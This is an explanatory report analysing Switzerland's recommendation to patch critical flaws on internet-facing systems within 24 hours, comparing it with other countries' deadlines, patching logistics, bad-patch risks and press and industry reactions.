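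Counting the 24 hours from the patch's release is the safer reading, because attackers can exploit the flaw before the victim learns of the patch. Nights and weekends count under this reading, so a patch released at 18:00 on a Friday is due by 18:00 on Saturday.

The agency doesn't define "critical" in either language. It could mean the vendor's grade, a CVSS score of 9.0 or more, or the agency's judgment, and these differed for Java4Shell. A company that filters its updates by Oracle's score would have postponed the Java4Shell patch and could have cited the score as its reason.

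The word "critical" also describes the update rather than the flaw. Vendors often fix dozens of flaws in one update. If one of them is critical, the whole update is presumably due within a day, so the less serious flaws get patched early too. If a vendor ships each fix separately, the less serious flaws have no deadline.

The recommendation applies to systems "accessible via the internet". This clearly includes a public website and excludes an office laptop that only fetches e-mail. A server that accepts connections only from a list of approved addresses is harder to classify, because it is on the internet but strangers can't connect to it. The agency recommends such lists in the same notice as a way to reduce exposure, so it would be odd if a company that had set one up got no extra time to patch. The agency leaves companies to decide whether the 24-hour limit applies to such servers.

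Under the sentence's wording, a company should install the update within 24 hours even if it has already blocked the attack another way, such as with a filter that keeps the service running. The lack of an alternative to patching is notable because vendors and security companies often publish a workaround within hours, and both India and Australia accept one. The only exception is the most drastic mitigation, taking the system off the internet. If a company does this within 24 hours, the sentence no longer applies to that system, and the company can test the patch at its own pace.

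If no patch exists yet, there is no release to count from and so no deadline. The other measures in the notice still apply.

Read literally, the sentence made every critical patch missing from a company's public systems overdue on the day the agency published the notice, including patches released years earlier. When CISA set up its catalog of exploited flaws in 2021, it gave agencies six months to fix the older ones. The Swiss notice has no such transition period. Old flaws are arguably the most urgent, since the agents look for known flaws, but a company with a hundred overdue patches can't install them all in a day, and the notice doesn't include an order of priority.

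The agency addresses the list to companies in Switzerland, but six of the ten institutions in the count of 2 December were cantonal authorities. They fall under the more general appeal at the top of the notice, where the agency also strongly advises operators of critical infrastructure to take the necessary measures.

The recommendation is advice, worded with "should", so a company can take longer without asking permission or recording its reasons. The missing definitions therefore matter less, because nobody will have to rule on whether an update was critical or when the 24 hours began. But two companies can both believe they are following the recommendation while one patches a week later than the other.

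On 2 December, a week after the notice, a Netzwoche article carried milder advice from the agency, which was to update software and systems regularly, with no mention of 24 hours. Schütz said in the article that attacks were becoming faster and more intense, but that he did not expect an "apocalypse" of them. The two recommendations are compatible because the deadline is for organizations with public servers, while regular updating is advice for anyone with a computer. But a small business that read only the article would not know about the deadline.

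### The other five measures

Patching is second on the list of six, after limiting what is exposed, and it is the only measure with a number attached.

To limit exposure, the Swiss NCSC suggests putting fewer systems on the internet and restricting access to the rest. Methods include allowing only approved addresses and geo-blocking, which refuses connections from chosen countries. A determined attacker can get around geo-blocking by renting a server in Switzerland, but it keeps out much of the automated traffic from elsewhere.

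The third measure is multi-factor authentication (MFA) or passkeys. MFA requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. Passkeys replace the password with a cryptographic key stored on the user's device. The agency wants one or the other "without exception" for internal resources that staff can reach over the internet, such as webmail and VPNs. This wording is stronger than the agency's wording on patching, and it fits the agency's account of the attacks, since a second factor makes a guessed password almost useless.

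The remaining measures are to give each user and program as few access rights as possible, watch for unusual behavior and data volumes, and regularly test the network by attacking it. The next table shows how all six measures apply to the two methods of entry the agency describes and to a flaw that has no patch.

| Measure | Default or guessed password | Known flaw with a patch | Flaw without a patch |
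|---|---|---|---|
| Limit exposure | Attacker can't reach the login page | Attacker can't reach the flaw | Attacker can't reach the flaw |
| Patch within 24 hours | No effect | Removes the flaw | No effect |
| MFA or passkeys | Stops most attempts | Helps only if the attack needs a login | Helps only if the attack needs a login |
| Fewest possible rights | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
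| Watch for unusual behavior | Can shorten the attack | Can shorten the attack | Can shorten the attack |
| Regular test attacks | Finds the weak password | Finds the missing patch | Rarely finds the flaw |

Several of these measures would have been of little use against the break-in at Lugano. The university wanted strangers to fill in its forms, so it could hardly have restricted the server to approved addresses. A second factor doesn't stop an attacker whose exploit bypasses the login. Monitoring looks more promising, because a program that opens every file on a forms server at once behaves very differently from an employee who reads one application after another. An alarm on 9 November might have saved the data that the intruders took later. Instead, the staff noticed the break-in because the forms stopped working properly.

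The agency also gives operators of critical infrastructure technical indicators, such as typical log traces, for recognizing attacks by these tools. It doesn't publish them in the notice, perhaps because attackers would read them too. Small companies that don't operate critical infrastructure must therefore monitor their systems without these indicators.

### The other 24-hour rule

Swiss operators of critical infrastructure now have two 24-hour limits: a recommended one for installing a patch, and an older, legally binding one for reporting serious attacks to the Swiss NCSC. According to *Cross-border cyberthreats require international solutions*, the government designed the reporting duty to fit international standards and EU directives, so that operators active in several countries would face similar duties.

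| | Patching recommendation | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Install a critical update on an internet-facing system | Report a serious cyberattack |
| The 24 hours start | When the vendor releases the update | When the victim discovers the attack |
| Who | Companies and operators of critical infrastructure | Operators of critical infrastructure, with exemptions for many smaller ones |
| Force | Advice | Law, with fines possible since October 2025 |

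The two 24-hour periods start at different points, which matters more than their equal length. The patching period starts for everyone when the vendor releases the patch, even for a company whose administrator is on holiday. The reporting period starts separately for each victim when it discovers the attack, which can be long after the break-in. The intruders got into the university's server on 9 November. If the staff discovered them on 17 November, a report on 18 November, nine days after the break-in, would still have been on time.

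Both time limits can also apply to the same flaw, but they run independently. Suppose a vendor releases a critical patch for a water company's remote access gateway at 10:00 on a Monday. The recommended time to patch ends at 10:00 on Tuesday. The company hasn't patched, an agent breaks in on Wednesday, and an employee notices at 09:00 on Friday. The law requires a report by 09:00 on Saturday. If the company reports by then, it has broken no rule, even though it didn't follow the patching recommendation.

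### Three flaws under six rules

The Swiss deadline is short but covers little. The comparison below applies it and the American, Indian, Australian and British rules to three flaws. "Exploited" means that attackers are known to use the flaw and CISA has listed it. No attacks using the two critical flaws are known.

| Rule | Critical flaw, internet-facing, not exploited | Medium-severity flaw, internet-facing, exploited | Critical flaw, internal system, not exploited |
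|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss recommendation | 24 hours | None | None |
| US directive BOD 26-04 | 3, 14 or 60 days | 3 or 14 days | 60 days or the next system upgrade |
| India's CERT-In blueprint | 1 day | 12 hours where feasible | 3 days on a high-value system, otherwise none given |
| Australia's Essential Eight | 48 hours | 48 hours | A month for an operating system; 48 hours where the threat is high |
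| UK NCSC guidance of 2024 | 5 days | 5 days | 14 days |
| Britain's Cyber Essentials | 14 days | None | 14 days |

The American entries vary because the directive doesn't base deadlines on severity. For the first flaw, an agency has three days if attackers can automate the attack and gain total control, 14 days if only one of these is true, and 60 days if neither is. Few critical flaws would get 60 days, since a critical score usually means an attacker can take over the system. The Indian entry for the second flaw assumes that the 12 hours apply to every internet-facing system.

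The Swiss and Indian deadlines for the first flaw are the same length, but the Swiss wording is stricter. CERT-In accepts a mitigation within the day and doesn't specify when the day begins, while the Swiss text, at least in English, calls for the patch itself within a day of its release. This makes the Swiss recommendation the strictest of the six on paper for a critical flaw on a public server. It is also among the weakest in force, because a Swiss company that misses the deadline has only disregarded advice. A US agency that takes four days to fix a flaw with a three-day deadline has violated a binding directive, and a British company that takes three weeks can lose its certificate.

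The order is nearly reversed for the second flaw. India allows 12 hours, Australia 48, and the United States three days if attackers can automate the attack or gain total control. Only Switzerland and Cyber Essentials set no deadline. A Swiss company could follow the recommendation fully, patching every critical flaw within an hour, and still leave this one open for months while attackers were using it.

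That gap is hard to reconcile with the agency's own description of the threat, in which agents look for known flaws and switch to another method when one fails. A human intruder might not bother with a medium-severity flaw that yields only limited access, but an agent can try it with almost no effort and then look for a second flaw to combine it with.

The agency can also identify critical flaws in its notices about individual flaws, such as the one it published for Java4Shell. A company can decide for itself by treating every flaw in CISA's public catalog as critical if it affects one of the company's internet-facing systems. This stretches the usual technical meaning of "critical", but it is a natural reading of advice that the agency gave because of attacks.

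The third flaw has no Swiss deadline because the system is internal. The agency doesn't explain why it excludes internal systems, but doing so keeps the work manageable. All the other rules set some deadline for such a flaw, though CERT-In does so only for high-value systems and the American deadline can be as late as the next upgrade. An agent that has already got in with a guessed password can attack an unpatched internal server next, and the Swiss notice relies on restricted access rights and monitoring to stop it from getting further.

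An internal system can also become accessible from the internet. If an administrator opens a server to the internet so that a supplier can maintain it remotely, a critical patch released three weeks earlier is already 20 days overdue under the Swiss recommendation. It is safer to install the missing patches before opening the connection.

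## What it takes to install a patch within a day

Installing a patch on a VPN gateway and restarting it takes less than an hour. Most of the 24 hours goes to other things, above all the delay before anyone reads the vendor's notice.

### Nine steps at a mid-sized firm

A hypothetical Swiss firm has 200 employees, two administrators who work from 08:00 to 17:00, one VPN gateway, and one web application, a PHP customer portal. A critical patch comes out at 19:00 on a Tuesday, so the deadline is 19:00 on Wednesday. The table gives rough guesses of how long one administrator needs. Each column is a separate case.

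| Step | VPN gateway | Web application |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the release | 13 h | 13 h |
| Find the affected systems | 15 min | 1 h |
| Decide | 30 min | 30 min |
| Save evidence and back up | 45 min | 1 h |
| Test | 30 min | 2 h |
| Install | 30 min | 15 min |
| Restart | 15 min | 5 min |
| *Patch running* | *Wednesday 10:45* | *Wednesday 12:50* |
| Verify | 30 min | 1 h |
| Check for an earlier break-in | 2 h | 2 h |
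| *Finished* | *Wednesday 13:15* | *Wednesday 15:50* |

The firm meets the deadline both times. But nobody at the firm knows about the patch for 13 of the 15 hours and 45 minutes before the gateway runs the new software. If the patch had come out at 19:00 on a Friday, nobody would have read the notice until Monday morning, 61 hours later, and the deadline would have passed on Saturday evening.

An alert that rings an administrator's phone therefore helps more than a faster installation. Some software makers also give advance notice. On the evening of 20 October 2026, PHP's maintainers told users to prepare for fixes to two critical flaws (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*). An administrator who saw the warning could find the affected servers, get permission and make a backup before the patch was released.

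It is easy to tell whether the gateway is affected, because it has one model name and one version number. The portal has several layers, including the operating system, the web server, PHP and perhaps a publishing system such as WordPress, and each has its own patches. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the October fix came in four PHP versions (8.2.35, 8.3.36, 8.4.27 and 8.5.12), so the administrator had to know which series the portal used. Linux distributors often add a fix to the version they already ship, so a patched server can look unpatched.

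Getting a decision can take far longer than half an hour. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake et al., 2022) covers two organizations that patched healthcare systems together. Their normal schedule allowed four weeks from release to installation, but 132 of the 232 finished tasks ran late, and 54% of those delays arose during installation. The most frequent cause was poor coordination, which included waiting for hospitals to approve the downtime. In one case, a ban on system changes from 15 November to 3 December forced staff to reschedule a hospital's patches.

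The invented firm can avoid most of this with a standing rule that administrators may interrupt either system for up to an hour to install a critical patch. The rule has to cover working hours, because if the manager insists on restarting the gateway after 20:00, when few people work remotely, the patch is at least an hour late. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends that companies first measure how long they take to patch every affected machine, then work out which safeguards are essential and which exist only because of bureaucratic inertia.

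Before installing anything, the administrator saves the gateway's settings and takes a snapshot, or complete copy, of the portal's server. If attackers are already using the flaw, the administrator first copies the logs and the computer's memory.

The firm can test the portal's patch on a copy by logging in, placing an order and uploading a document. It probably doesn't own a spare gateway, so it spends the half hour for testing that patch searching for other people's reports of problems, and it will find few on the first morning. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023), a study of how administrators share such reports online, explains that the risk of a bad patch is highest on release, because users discover the faults only as they install it on many kinds of systems.

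A running program keeps the old code in memory until it restarts, so a server can have the fixed files on its disk and still be vulnerable. Some patches need more than one restart, and the tools in the healthcare study couldn't always detect this in advance.

Verifying the patch means checking which version is actually running and having somebody log in from outside the building. The last step, looking for signs of a break-in, is worth taking even after a very fast patch, because Amazon had seen attackers use the PHP flaws before the fix was public (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). On the portal, the administrator would look for unfamiliar files in the website's folders, since security researchers expected attackers to install "web shells", small programs that let them control a server through a web page.

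### What automatic updates and hosting remove

With automatic updates, nobody has to learn of the patch, approve it or install it. If the gateway checks for updates at 02:00 each night, it runs the new version seven hours after the release instead of almost 16. However, an update may break logins, and the firm may not find out until 08:00. Somebody still has to check that the update worked and look for intruders.

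A firm's web host can install a patch without the firm having to do anything. Whittaker reported that researchers and PHP's maintainers spent months getting the October fix to the largest web hosts before releasing it to everyone on 21 October. Customers of those hosts may have been safe before the 24 hours began. The expected mass attacks didn't come, but the flaws were hard to exploit, and many servers elsewhere were still unpatched at the end of the month.

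A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad patch by installing it on a few machines first. If the portal runs on two servers, the administrator can patch one, send it a tenth of the visitors for an hour, and patch the other if nothing breaks. This doesn't work with a single gateway. If the firm had a spare, it could patch that first, switch the staff over to it, and then patch the original with little interruption to remote work. For a firm of 200 people, a spare may well cost less than one day without remote access.

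### Who can't patch within a day

Small firms without night staff can meet a deadline that ends on Wednesday evening but not one that ends on Saturday. They can switch on automatic updates or pay a service provider to be on call. A cheaper measure is to close remote access outside working hours. A gateway that is open only from 07:00 to 19:00 on weekdays is reachable for 60 of the 168 hours in a week. If a patch comes out on Friday evening, the gateway can stay closed until the administrator installs the patch on Monday. A public website has to stay online, but a filtering service can protect it until it is patched. Krebs reported that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, switched on rules against the PHP attacks at 03:02 UTC (05:02 in Switzerland) on 21 October.

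The computers that run a turbine or a bottling line are harder to patch because a restart stops production, and the manufacturer often has to approve the patch first. The plant can keep these computers off the internet and have engineers connect through a separate gateway, which the administrator can patch within a day while the machines keep running. The "allow list" in the Swiss NCSC's notice helps if it contains only the maintenance company's addresses.

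Hospitals face similar limits with scanners and infusion pumps. Regulators approve a medical device in a particular configuration, so the hospital usually can't install a patch until the manufacturer has checked it. In the healthcare study, older systems that supported critical medical services delayed some patches for months. Replacing those systems or paying for extended support was expensive and introduced other risks. The usual mitigation is to put such devices on a separate network that has no connection to the internet and allows only the traffic the devices need. A doctor who wants to see the images from home then connects to an ordinary server, which the hospital can patch normally.

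PHP's maintainers no longer support version 8.1 or anything older, so they released no patch for those versions, although the October flaws affected versions back to 5.4. A firm still using one of them had to move the portal to a newer version, which can take weeks if the portal's code depends on old features. Some could instead get a fix from their Linux distributor, and others could filter the traffic or take the site offline, as the owners of hundreds of websites did. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) asks boards to tolerate less risk from unsupported internet-facing services and to replace them much more urgently, with extra monitoring until they are gone.

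A customer that relies on a slow service provider can't install the patch itself, even if its own staff are available. It can write a deadline into the next contract, but that won't speed up the current patch. In the meantime, it can often restrict who may log in, put a filtering service in front of the site, or point the site's web address at a plain page elsewhere. Redirecting the address works only if the provider's server then refuses direct connections, because attackers may already know the server's IP address.

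Most of these measures don't meet the Swiss recommendation to the letter, but they still remove a large part of the risk.

### How often patches go wrong

Administrators' fear of bad patches has some basis. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) tracked 112 patches from 1999 to 2001 and found that vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 of them, or 18%. Shostack, a co-author, later put the rate at about one patch in six on a mailing list. He also said that "bad patches stand out in an admin's memory" while good ones are forgotten, so the risk feels larger than it is.

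*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) distinguishes patches that vendors revise because they left part of the flaw open from those revised because they added a new bug. An incomplete fix is no reason to wait, because a firm that installs it is usually no worse off than before and only has to patch again. Beale's *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) reports that Li and Paxson examined more than 4,000 security fixes in open-source software and estimated that about 7% were incomplete and 5% caused a new problem. Only the 5% count against patching early, and many of those problems would never interrupt a service.

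Beale's own figures for Linux are lower. For every 100 fixes that developers made to the system's core between 2018 and 2023, they wrote 2.4 repairs to those fixes within 30 days and 5.2 within 180 days. Most users would never have noticed the faults being repaired. Fixes of one or two lines needed an average of 0.023 repairs each within two years, compared with 0.351 for fixes of 81 to 160 lines. The typical security fix changed seven lines.

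The worst faulty updates are rare but very expensive. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its protection software, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and airlines, hospitals and banks lost days of work. The update contained new detection rules rather than a patch, and it went to all customers at once, even those who had chosen to stay a version behind, so administrators couldn't have avoided it by postponing patches. CrowdStrike could have avoided most of the damage with a staged rollout, which it later introduced.

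### The outages of November 2026

A week of outages in November 2026 renewed the question of whether patching had become too hasty. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), lists them. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. A network fault grounded US airliners for more than four hours on 13 November. JPMorgan Chase delayed payments on 16 November, and Apple's services and an internal network of the US National Security Agency (NSA) went down on 17 November. The companies and the government found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

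Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed patching for the NSA's outage. He told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after administrators patched them in response to the PHP alert. The NSA spoke of "scheduled routine maintenance", according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). The two accounts can both be true. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November, according to DiMolfetta's *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (2026).

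The outage is weak evidence against a 24-hour deadline. PHP's maintainers had released the fix on 21 October, 27 days before the outage, so nobody had rushed it onto the network within a day. The network, which carried classified messages, was also internal, and the Swiss deadline doesn't cover internal systems.

The other failures are even weaker evidence about fast patching. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix. It had begun installing the fix in the summer, and weeks of waiting had not exposed the defect. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Apple blamed an internal update, and neither company described the cause as a security patch.

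The number of patches may be a bigger danger than the speed of installing them, because an administrator who installs ten in one night won't easily find out which one broke the system. Senator Mark Warner said that AI's discovery of flaws put companies and agencies under pressure to patch "immediately, often all at once", on systems not built for that pace. In *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, Matishak (2026) reported that Clayton told Congress the rate of patching was rising and that mixing old and new equipment on a network made upgrades difficult.

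### Tampered and fake updates

A firm that installs every update immediately will also install any that attackers have tampered with. In 2020 intruders hid a back door in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, which normally proves where software comes from. Nobody discovered the back door for about nine months, so waiting two weeks to install the updates wouldn't have protected anyone.

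Waiting a short time before installing an update does help when someone quickly notices that it has been tampered with. In September 2025 attackers published tampered versions of several popular JavaScript packages, but developers spotted them within hours, so anyone who waited a day avoided them. A reasonable compromise is to rush only the security patches that a vendor has announced for internet-facing systems, and to delay ordinary updates by a few days.

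Fake updates are an easier trick for attackers. Once employees know that the firm has to patch within 24 hours, an urgent e-mail with a link to a "critical update" is plausible. Administrators should get the patch from the vendor's own site or the product's update function and check its signature. In 2002, Beattie and colleagues already considered such checks essential for automatic patching.

### The trade-off as a formula

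A simple formula compares the danger of waiting with the danger of a bad patch:

**Expected cost = L × F(t) + B × q(t)**

Here t is the delay between the release of a patch and its installation. L is the loss from a break-in, and F(t) is the chance that one happens before the patch is installed. B is the cost of a bad patch, and q(t) is the chance of installing one. F rises with the delay, while q falls because other users find the faults and vendors withdraw or correct the patch.

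The numbers below are invented. A break-in costs 500,000 francs and a bad patch 20,000. The chance of a bad patch falls from 4% after one day to 1% after 14 days. Over the same period, the chance of a break-in rises from 1% to 10% for an exposed system, and from 0.01% to 0.1% for an internal one.

| System | Delay | Break-in, L × F | Bad patch, B × q | Expected cost in francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
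| Exposed | 1 day | 5,000 | 800 | 5,800 |
| Exposed | 14 days | 50,000 | 200 | 50,200 |
| Internal | 1 day | 50 | 800 | 850 |
| Internal | 14 days | 500 | 200 | 700 |

Patching the exposed system on the first day saves 44,400 francs, but waiting is slightly cheaper for the internal system. Waiting lowers the expected cost of a bad patch by 20,000 × 3%, or 600 francs, so patching early is cheaper whenever waiting would raise the chance of a break-in by more than 600 ÷ 500,000, or 0.12 percentage points. For the exposed system the chance rises by nine points, so F would have to be wrong by a very large factor for waiting to be cheaper. The chance of a bad patch matters less, since patching on the first day would cost 8,600 francs even if that chance were 18%, the rate at which vendors revised their patches in the 2002 study.

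The formula can also help decide how long to test. If the chance of a break-in rises evenly over the 13 days, each hour of delay costs about 144 francs. A two-hour test that catches half of all bad patches costs 288 francs in added risk and saves 400, so it is worth doing. A test that takes another full day costs about 3,460 francs and can't save more than 800. But the risk may jump within an hour, when somebody publishes an exploit, and after that even the two-hour test may be too long.

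Two changes would reverse the results in the table. If the administrator can undo a bad patch within minutes and B falls to 2,000 francs, the internal system costs 130 francs after one day and 520 after 14, so early patching is cheaper there too. If the exposed system belongs to a hospital and its failure would cost two million francs, it costs 85,000 francs after one day and 70,000 after 14. The hospital would do better to wait, and better still to block the attack with a mitigation while it tests the patch.

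### The study of 2002

Beattie and colleagues used nearly the same quantities. Under their rule, an administrator should patch as soon as the expected cost of a bad patch, plus the work of installing it, is no higher than the expected cost of a break-in. They left the work out of the final version because vendors were making installation easier. If recovering from a break-in costs C times as much as recovering from a bad patch, the rule becomes:

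**Patch when q(t) ≤ C × F(t)**

With the invented numbers, C is 25. The exposed system passes the test on the first day, since 4% is less than 25 × 1%. The internal system fails that day, since 4% is more than 25 × 0.01%, but passes by day 14.

The total risk is lowest when waiting one more day adds as much expected loss from break-ins as it removes from bad patches. This can be earlier or later than the point where the two risks are equal, which the paper gives as the point of lowest total risk. The paper's rule is still a useful rough guide when one risk is far larger than the other.

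They could measure q but not F, because the chance of a break-in differed too much from one site to another. So they looked at when people had discovered the 20 bad patches. The median was 17.5 days after release, and the slowest discovery took 500 days. The curve of discoveries flattened after about 10 days and again after about 30, and they suggested patching at one of those two points. With only 20 bad patches, these bends could easily be chance, a weakness they acknowledged. Waiting ten days would also have avoided fewer than half of the bad patches.

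The advice was for services that had to stay online and for administrators who lacked the staff to test everything at once. The authors accepted that a site at very high risk might have to patch immediately. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later built a richer model for large organizations, in which the timing of patches depends on how much an organization values secrecy compared with keeping its systems running.

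The biggest change since then is how soon attackers exploit a flaw after its patch is released. The ten-day advice drew on research that found exploitation peaking long after release, but attackers were trying the Ivanti Sentry exploit within about a day. An administrator who followed that advice would have patched the gateway about nine days too late. Undoing a bad patch on a virtual server also takes much less work now, and vendors can see crashes at thousands of customers within minutes.

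The paper noted in a footnote that its advice to delay patching would work much less well if everyone followed it, because a delay is useful only if somebody else installs the patch first and finds the faults. Vendors can now arrange this by sending an update to a small share of customers first, but when the flaw is critical, each hour of this trial leaves the remaining customers exposed.

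## How industry responded

Swiss press coverage in the two weeks after 24 November was mostly about the attacks. Journalists reported the 24-hour deadline, sometimes inaccurately, and the security specialists they quoted discussed how attackers were getting faster rather than whether companies should patch more quickly. Few people or organisations responded publicly to the deadline itself, and no company in this coverage announced a change to its patching. The arguments about whether such a short deadline makes sense come mainly from the United States, where CISA had issued its three-day rule in June.

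### How the Swiss press passed on the deadline

On the morning after the notice, Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI* (2026) repeated the notice's German sentence on patching almost word for word, including its restriction to critical updates and internet-facing systems. Half an hour later, Netzwoche's *Cyberangriffe mit KI-Agenten erreichen die Schweiz* (2026) listed "patch management" among the measures without the 24-hour figure. ICTjournal's *C'est officiel* (2026) reported the news for French-speaking readers that afternoon.

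A day later, Swiss IT Magazine's *BACS bestätigt erfolgreiche Hackerangriffe von KI-Agenten* shortened the sentence to advice that companies install "updates" within 24 hours of release. This version starts the 24 hours at release, a starting point the German original lacks, but it drops both of the original's limits. On 6 December, La Télé's *Cyberattaques liées à l'IA en Suisse* (2026) carried a news agency report on the twelve reported attacks but omitted the patching advice.

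The table shows what a reader of each report would have learned about two patches.

| Report | Critical patch for a VPN gateway | Routine update for an office laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Inside IT, 25 November | Within 24 hours | No deadline |
| Netzwoche, 25 November | No deadline given | No deadline given |
| Swiss IT Magazine, 26 November | Within 24 hours of release | Within 24 hours of release |
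| Netzwoche, 2 December | Update regularly | Update regularly |
| La Télé, 6 December | No advice | No advice |

The magazine's version is far more demanding than the agency's. A firm with 200 laptops and one VPN gateway would have to update all 201 machines within a day, instead of just the gateway. It could also no longer wait a few days before installing ordinary updates, a delay that can protect it from tampered ones. An administrator who read only this version could reasonably have dismissed the advice as impossible.

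The three reports of 25 November and the one of 26 November all go back to a single notice, so they show that the news spread but not that anyone agreed with it. None of them contains a position taken by anyone outside the agency.

### What Swiss security firms noticed

Three Swiss specialists did comment on the attacks, and some of what they said bears on patching.

Cyrill Brunschwiler runs the Swiss business of Compass Security, which helps companies fend off and analyze cyberattacks. In Corriere del Ticino's *I ciberattacchi alle aziende svizzere accelerano* (2026), he said that his firm had seen more cases that year and that the methods were basically familiar. He said the big change was how little time attackers now need, once inside a company network, to explore it, widen their access rights and steal data. He expected a significant increase in automated attacks.

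This is a reason to patch quickly, although Brunschwiler didn't put it that way. A company that leaves a gateway unpatched relies on noticing an intruder before the damage is done, and it has less time to do that when intruders move faster.

Ernesto Hartmann, head of cyber defense at the security company InfoGuard, said his team was investigating several cases in which attackers had used AI agents. He had noticed that the use of agents sometimes gives defenders an unexpected advantage, because agents carry out so many actions in a short time that they attract more attention than an experienced person working by hand. But it then takes longer to work out what the attack did to the company's systems, according to Ticinonews' *Sempre più ciberattacchi alle aziende svizzere* (2026).

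Hartmann's observation helps only companies that monitor their networks, with staff or software. A small firm without monitoring faces the long clean-up without the early warning, so it would gain more from a fast patch than a bank whose staff monitor the network overnight.

In Ticinonews' *Attacchi con l'IA, l'esperto* (2026), Marco Carrera of the company Tinext compared an AI agent to a small hacker who never eats, drinks or sleeps. He said several agents can divide the work, with one checking systems on the internet, another looking for flaws and a third attacking, so an attack costs much less than when it took a team of skilled people. Any company or public body can therefore quickly become a target. He could imagine power cuts or tampering with wastewater systems in the worst case, but he thought Swiss pragmatism was keeping the situation under control.

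Cheaper attacks can make small firms worthwhile targets. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, if an attack costs 5,000 francs and succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a criminal needs to earn 500,000 francs from each success to break even. At 50 francs an attempt, 5,000 francs is enough. Many small companies could never have paid half a million, which gave them some protection. If Carrera is right, they are losing this protection, which would justify the agency's decision to address its deadline to companies in general and not just to operators of critical infrastructure.

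Corriere del Ticino also lists a series of attacks on well-known Swiss organizations in the fall. Attackers hit a software supplier of the federal pension fund Publica in late September and the aerospace supplier Beyond Gravity in early October. In November they stole shipment data from the haulage company Planzer, including data on orders from the online shop Galaxus. The sports retailer Ochsner Sport reported unauthorized access to online customers' data, hackers threatened to publish data allegedly stolen from the drug company Roche, and ransomware hit two clinics in Ticino. The list helps explain why the specialists were talking about attacks, but it leaves out how the intruders got in, so it isn't evidence for or against a patching deadline.

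On 3 December, the federal government offered companies and public bodies two new methods for protecting their essential activities, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Ciberattacchi, da Berna nuovi strumenti di difesa* (2026). This was probably not a reaction to the November attacks, because such methods take longer than nine days to write. The Swiss cyber agency had also already developed a method for cybersecurity and resilience in 2025, as Swiss IT Magazine noted in February.

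### Too short for the staff available

The debate over the American three-day rule is more useful for judging a short deadline, although that rule is binding and the Swiss 24-hour deadline is advice.

When CISA announced its rule, The Record questioned whether federal agencies could follow it. Many are short of money and have no advanced security experts of their own. Agencies have to sort flaws by the four questions, then patch the urgent ones faster than any earlier directive required.

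CISA pointed to its offer of help, the 180-day preparation period and its test at one agency, where only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day limit. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, argued that the directive's clear definitions and timelines would help agencies plan their resources.

The 1% figure is a good answer to concerns about workload, but a weaker one to concerns about staffing. An agency with one urgent patch a month still needs someone who can install it on a Saturday, even if it can postpone a hundred minor ones. CISA's Chris Butera argued more simply that defenders "cannot afford to take weeks" over systems that attackers can exploit automatically and in large numbers. That argument rules out the old deadlines, but it doesn't show that three days is feasible. Compliance figures will be better evidence than either side's expectations, but the preparation period doesn't end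 until 7 December.

The same objection would be stronger in Switzerland in one respect, because the NCSC in Bern asked companies to act "without delay" and gave them no time to prepare. It would be weaker in another, because this is only a recommendation, and a Swiss company that can't find anyone on a Saturday has broken no rule.

### Too long to stop the first attacks

Petrunov (2026), by contrast, argued in *CISA BOD 26-04* that three days may be too long. The piece appeared in August on the blog of Action1, which sells automatic patching software. His main evidence is Action1's own report on software flaws, which found that attackers had used 28.3% of flaws with public exploits within 24 hours of disclosure. An agency that takes the full three days could remain exposed for two days after the attacks begin, though he concedes that this doesn't mean it will be the next victim.

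Action1's figure of 28.3% probably describes a much smaller group than all flaws with public exploits, perhaps only the flaws that attackers are known to have used. VulnCheck counted 10,480 flaws with 2025 CVE numbers that had public exploits, and 28.3% of these would be almost 3,000 flaws attacked within a day. Yet VulnCheck found only 884 newly exploited flaws in all of 2025, including ones that were years old. Among flaws known to have been exploited, VulnCheck found that 29% were attacked on or before the day of publication, which is close to Action1's figure.

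The inference also has a problem, because even a 24-hour deadline can come too late for flaws that attackers use in the first 24 hours. The number of flaws that attackers first use between the 24th and 72nd hours matters more for choosing between a one-day and a three-day deadline, but Petrunov doesn't give that figure.

Suppose attackers eventually use 1,000 flaws, starting on 283 in the first day, 40 in the next two days and the rest later. If an organization always patches at the deadline, cutting the deadline from three days to one lets it patch only 40 more flaws before the first attack. It still patches the other 283 late, but by up to two days less, which can help a lot because attackers don't reach every vulnerable system in the first hours. The benefit of the shorter deadline depends on how quickly attacks spread from the first victim to the rest, which Action1's percentage doesn't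 measure.

Petrunov is more convincing on how organizations lose time. After a flaw becomes public, someone has to find it on the organization's machines, open a ticket and assign the job before the repair can begin, while an attacker needs none of these steps. He recommends treating three days as a ceiling and setting a shorter internal deadline. CISA would probably agree, since its own timetable recommends 24 hours from listing for the most dangerous exploited flaws.

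Action1 has an obvious commercial interest in faster patching. Its article moves from the American 72-hour deadline for urgent flaws to how Action1's product can get patches installed in under 24 hours. The product rolls patches out in stages, called "update rings", and by default waits seven days between rings. With two rings at the default setting, the second group would get its patches four days after the American deadline and six days after the Swiss one. Administrators can cut the wait to hours or minutes, but Petrunov acknowledges that this leaves less time for faults to show up before the patch reaches more machines.

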